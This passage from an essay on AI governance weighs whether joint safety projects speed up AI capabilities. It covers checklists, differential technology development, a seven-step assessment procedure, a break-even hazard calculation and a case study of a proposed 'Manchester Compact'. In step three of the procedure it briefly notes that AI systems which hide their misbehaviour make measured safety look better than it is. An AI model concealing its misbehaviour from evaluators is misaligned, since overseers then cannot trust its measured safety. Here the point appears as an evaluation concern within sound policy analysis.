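- It helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions.
- People with more general intelligence or education tend to be better at the skill.
- Safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities.

A tick counts against the work but doesn't settle whether it is net safe. RLHF would have received a tick even in 2017, when researchers used it to train simulated robots, because the general goals include learning to make a series of decisions.

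One of the example sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in covers adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to cope with pictures altered to fool it. The method gets no ticks for capabilities because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. For the same reasons, few companies use it. Methods that do well on this part of the sheet may therefore most need a common rule to get companies to adopt them.

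Another sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves morally. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, its creators sped up text generation in a popular software library, which also helps capability research. They left the box unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. That is a sensible judgment about what would have happened anyway, but Hendrycks and Mazeika were assessing their own work.

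The sheet works much better for a new training method than for most coordination. METR's chart and Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview contain no method to test, and the Model Context Protocol doesn't change the model. Measuring a model before and after each of them would show no capability externality.

Measuring both effects also leaves open how to compare them. The forum post *Dual useness is a ratio* argues against treating dual use as a yes-or-no question. It objects that RLHF helped a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but only a little with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. A ratio is better than a yes or no, but it can still mislead. For example, a method that raises a safety score by 20 percent and a capability score by 5 percent has a ratio of four to one, but it has probably increased total risk if the safety score measures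 politeness and the capability is hacking.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter advice is to avoid capability externalities altogether. Anyone following it doesn't have to decide how much acceleration a safety gain justifies, but would also have to reject a project that prevented a disaster and sped up AI capabilities by a day.

### Differential technology development

An older idea is to change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technological development* means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made it a principle for research funders and regulators. Their forum summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, describes four kinds of technology:

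| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Nuclear weapons |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to make it less harmful | The permissive action link |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology | Vaccines against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

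*Differential Technology Development*, co-authored by Sandberg, illustrates this principle with powerful quantum computers, which will be able to break nearly all current encryption. Because researchers can foresee this, they can spread new kinds of encryption before such computers exist. The new encryption directly reduces the danger and doesn't help anyone build a quantum computer.

AI safety work is rarely this easy to classify. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies and indirect effects, because both are hard to predict. RLHF belongs in the safety row because it modifies a risky technology, but it also helped that technology reach a hundred million people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that programs for finding software flaws may also help attackers, so policymakers have to judge whether a defensive project brings a net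 benefit.

Putting a technology in the right row also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it properly. Sandberg mentions that the American military was slow to adopt permissive action links and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Developing a defence before the attack it counters can still leave people worse off. Suppose a joint project brings the defence forward by six months and the attack by three. The defence has a longer head start, but if the rest of AI has also sped up by three months, people have three months less to prepare for every other danger. Sandbrink and colleagues present their principle as one way to find options that then need a fuller assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the idea under a new name.

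### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ding's guarantee covers warnings that bring a lab no outside reward, so an assessor can test a lab's motives by asking whether it would still issue the warning if doing so brought no publicity, subsidy or customers. A yes is good evidence only about a warning and a single accident, so it can't show that a benchmark or a technical standard is net safe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests watching the gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

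gap = AI capability − capacity for control

One desirable aim, on this account, is to keep the gap between capabilities and control from widening as AI's benefits grow. This has the advantage of letting capabilities grow as long as control keeps up. But nobody has a common scale for measuring the gap, and the paper acknowledges that a stable gap doesn't establish safety, since the same capability is more dangerous in a system with access to a power grid.

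For hacking capabilities, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) offers three approaches instead of a choice between sharing and secrecy: promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default. The aim is to help defenders more than attackers. Project Glasswing worked roughly this way. Choosing recipients well can make a capability less harmful, but it doesn't stop rivals from learning that the capability exists.

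*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets standards of evidence for claimed safety gains, and these rise with the stakes. Researchers whose results will steer other research should write down their analysis plan in advance. A claim that a method reduces risk needs independent checking or a deliberate attempt to refute it, and a claim that will inform a deployment or a government decision needs the full set of checks. These are good rules for establishing a joint project's safety benefit, but they don't cover how much the project might speed up AI capabilities.

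### A procedure

An assessor can combine the useful parts of these tests by taking seven steps in order, preferably before the project begins.

1. *State the counterfactual.* Write down what labs and governments would do without the project, and when. Include those who aren't taking part, because they will respond to it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* gives two reasons why a project may achieve less than it seems to. Companies may have done similar work anyway, if it was good for business. And a project that prevents visible failures also removes warning signs that would have prompted others to act. Research on verifying treaties is an example of work that mostly avoids the second problem.

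2. *Name the route by which speed could rise.* The project might supply a useful technique, set a target, reveal what is possible, remove an obstacle to sales or build up an overhang. Someone who had no part in designing it should look for the route, since its designers have probably already persuaded themselves that there isn't one.

3. *Estimate the safety gain and the months of speed-up.* Give both as ranges, and express the gain as a share of total risk instead of a benchmark score. Suppose a danger makes up 20 percent of the total, a project would halve it at any lab that used the results, labs responsible for half of the danger would do so, and there is an even chance that they would have found an equivalent anyway. The gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. Measured gains may also need a discount, because AI systems that hide their misbehaviour make safety look better than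 it is, a problem that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises.

4. *Ask who receives each.* A safety method does more good if the careless labs adopt it too. A technique that helps only the labs in third and fourth place doesn't move the frontier at first, but it can make the leaders hurry. For work between rival states, Bucknall and colleagues' four risks are a useful checklist.

5. *Ask whether the safety part can be shared without the rest.* *Epistemic Norms* compares AI research with the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but not the recipe for making the drug. An evaluator can similarly publish results and keep the tasks private, or announce a finding now and release the details after a fixed delay. If the parts can be separated, the assessor should go back and judge the smaller project.

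6. *Ask whether anything binds speed.* *Against racing to AGI* points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, which is far less useful if nobody can hold back a system that turns out to be dangerous. A speed limit also reduces the harm from a useful technique, because labs that are already at the limit can't use it to go faster. The same project can therefore be harmful without a limit and safe with one.

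7. *Fix in advance the sign that would show failure.* Choose a measure, a threshold, a date and a consequence. An evaluator might promise to stop publishing a ranking if two labs quote it in product launches within a year. Without such a promise, the evaluator will be tempted to count the attention as a success.

For a safety benchmark, the third step should include a check of whether scores simply follow general capability.

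### The break-even rule

Once an assessor has estimates of the gain and the speed-up, a simple rule compares them. The effort is net safe if

hazard removed > months of speed-up × hazard added per month

Hazard here means *cumulative hazard* (H), the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H can be greater than 1, although a probability can't.

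Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives illustrative figures for the run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A joint project that cuts the hazard by 10 percent removes 0.139, which lowers the chance to about 71 percent. At the racing pace, each month of speed-up adds about 0.083 to the hazard, so a speed-up of about 1.7 months (0.139 / 0.083) cancels the gain.

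If the project speeds AI up by one month, it still lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.056 on balance, but if it speeds AI up by two months, it raises the risk by 0.027. The example in the procedure, with its gain of 2.5 percent, would raise the risk if it sped AI up by more than about 13 days.

All these inputs are assumptions. The monthly figure depends largely on the assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. That would reduce the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, an average reduction of 0.073 for each month of the pause, close to the 0.083 in the rule.

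Gan also reports results with other inputs, and they give different answers for the same 10 percent cut.

| Assumption | Cumulative hazard | Hazard added per month | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 75% chance of catastrophe, 18-month run-up | 1.39 | 0.083 | 1.7 months |
| 25% chance of catastrophe | 0.29 | 0.017 | 1.7 months |
| 36-month run-up | 1.39 | 0.104 | 1.3 months |
| 9-month run-up | 1.39 | 0.046 | 3.0 months |

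Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely gets the same answer, because both sides of the rule shrink together. This is partly built in, since Gan adjusted the low-risk case so that a pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. The answer depends on that proportion. In the baseline, a month of speed-up adds about 6 percent of the total hazard. If it added 2 percent, a 10 percent cut in hazard would offset five months of speed-up, and if it added 12 percent, the cut would offset less than one. For people who disagree about a joint project, it is therefore more useful to discuss how much progress safety researchers would make with an extra month than how dangerous AI is.

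A coordination effort can speed up capabilities more and still be net safe if the run-up is short, because speed also cuts the time spent with dangerous systems. For each month saved, the shorter exposure lowers the hazard by 0.064 in the 9-month case but only 0.026 in the 18-month case, while the lost safety knowledge raises it by about 0.11 in both.

In the model, if safety research achieved nothing, a month of speed-up would lower the hazard, and every project would pass. This depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the run-up ends. If dangerous systems remained dangerous afterwards, a speed-up would only make that later period of danger start sooner.

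Competition can reduce how much speed-up a project can cause and still be net safe. When safety research becomes more productive in the model, labs respond by racing harder, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. A 10 percent cut in hazard then becomes about 7 percent, enough to offset about 1.2 months of direct speed-up. Helping a new competitor can do even more harm. Adding a fourth racing lab shortens the run-up from 18 months to about 15 and raises the cumulative hazard by about 0.3, more than twice what the project removed. A shared safety tool that happened to bring another lab to the frontier would therefore not be net safe, even if it saved the leaders no time.

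The rule also leaves out the people whom earlier AI might cure, because net safety concerns only risk. It applies only to months within the run-up. A month lost years before that may matter less, because researchers would have spent it studying much weaker models.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI. Burnham said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

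1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The guardrails are aims that have not yet been written into an agreement, so any verdict has to be provisional.

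Without the Compact, the G20's most recent agreement on AI would be September's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and industrial growth. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all 20 members, including the United States and China, backed it and preferred existing regulators to new AI watchdogs. The leading American labs have already promised outside audits in the White House Accord, so the third guardrail would add little for them. It could add much more in China, which has frontier developers outside the Accord. The second guardrail would be new for the American labs too, because the Accord doesn't require them to publish what auditors find.

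The counterfactual also includes British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will put international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation. If the negotiations delay a law that would have bound developers in Britain, that delay should count against the Compact.

Each guardrail could speed AI up by a different route. Research on making AI do what people want can produce a better product, as RLHF did. Incident reports can show rivals what a lab's unreleased model can do. Shared standards for checking risks can become targets that labs aim for. Public confidence, the fourth guardrail, brings in customers, so it is the most likely to increase adoption. It is also the hardest to connect to any particular reduction in risk.

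The government has published no estimate of the safety gain. It is probably small at first, because nobody knows how to meet the most ambitious guardrail. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. On Gan's baseline figures, a Compact that removed 1 percent of the hazard would still be net safe if it sped up capabilities by up to about five days. A general declaration is unlikely to cause even that much speed-up, but detailed technical standards that opened new markets might.

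People everywhere would benefit from fewer accidents, while most of any speed-up would go to developers and their customers. Fully public incident reports would also help rival labs. The safety parts are easy to separate. Developers could send technical details confidentially to the institute or its foreign counterparts and publish a short account of the harm. The institute could share its findings and its methods for checking safeguards, while keeping its hardest tests private. Governments could also drop the promotional part of the fourth guardrail and keep the part about bad actors.

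The published terms don't limit speed, which is a serious omission because Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. Governments could partly fix this by spelling out what "step in" means in the first guardrail. The guardrail would limit speed to some extent if it required developers to show that they could stop an automated research system, and to stop it whenever an outside evaluator could no longer follow its work.

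Britain should name the signs of failure before the negotiations start. One sign would be that, by the end of 2027, no developer had delayed or changed a release because of an outside check under the Compact. Another would be that companies used the new standards mainly to reassure buyers. As it stands, the Compact is probably slightly net safe, because it would speed up AI very little and might bring some useful reporting. It would no longer be net safe if governments treated it as a reason not to pass binding rules.

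### Nobody can observe the counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, and guesses about it are poor. Estimates of how much sooner ChatGPT brought powerful AI, for example, ranged from one week to sixteen. The most basic objection to this procedure is that it gives these guesses a false precision. But anyone who approves or rejects a project already relies on such a guess, and writing it down at least lets others criticise it.

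A wide range of estimates for the speed-up can also be enough for a decision. On Gan's baseline figures, a safety gain of about 1.4 percent is needed to offset a speed-up of one week, and about 22 percent to offset sixteen weeks. Across that range, a project that removes 30 percent of the hazard is net safe and one that removes half a percent is not. The size of the speed-up changes the verdict only for projects in between.

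Organisers can gather better evidence on whether a project speeds up capabilities. Before announcing it, they can ask outside forecasters when labs would reach the same result without it. They can also give labs a shared tool at different times, in random order, and compare the progress of labs that have it with that of labs still waiting. With five or six labs, this comparison would detect only a large effect, and the waiting labs might copy the tool. It would still be stronger than most existing evidence about RLHF or FrontierMath.

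### Interested parties will do the scoring

Labs know the most about their own research, but they have an incentive to overstate a project's safety benefit and understate how much it speeds up capabilities. Their competitors may do the opposite to block a project that would help a rival. Labs can supply records of how they used a tool, but people with no stake in the outcome should write the analysis plan and make the estimate. For projects that will influence regulation, *Epistemic Norms* would require the strictest checks anyway.

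The number of scorers matters as well as their independence. Sandberg describes the *unilateralist's curse*, in which several well-meaning groups can each act alone and the one that most overestimates the benefits tends to act. Suppose five groups could each publish a dangerous tool, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

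Suppose five assessors vote on a project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful project and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good one. Requiring all five to approve would almost eliminate approvals of harmful projects, but it would block 41 percent of good ones. A majority vote would keep both error rates below 1 percent. Real assessors' mistakes are more correlated, because they read the same papers and often depend on the same few labs for access, so it would help to include some assessors from outside the field. Publication is hard to undo, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority for it.

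### Refusing dual-use work would rule out too much

Many safety researchers think that almost anything useful they do will help capabilities a little. A rule against all such work would have stopped RLHF, most work on reliable agents and many dangerous-capability tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that plenty of neglected safety problems didn't require advancing capabilities, and that other researchers were already doing the capability work. This is good advice for someone choosing a research topic, but it is less helpful to a consortium that has to make existing agents safer, because there may be no equally good project that doesn't also advance capabilities.

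In comments on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, one of its writers defends work that deliberately makes models better at alignment research. The writer argues that this work has a small effect on general capabilities compared with its benefit, and that just pointing to other projects without that risk isn't convincing, because those projects have their own difficulties. That is fair, but the argument then depends on how small the effect is and how large the benefit is, and an assessor still has to estimate both.

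The break-even rule allows dual-use work, but a project that speeds AI up more needs a larger safety gain to pass. Passing is only a minimum. If the same researchers could get the same safety gain from another project that speeds AI up by a month less, they should choose that project, even though both would be net safe.
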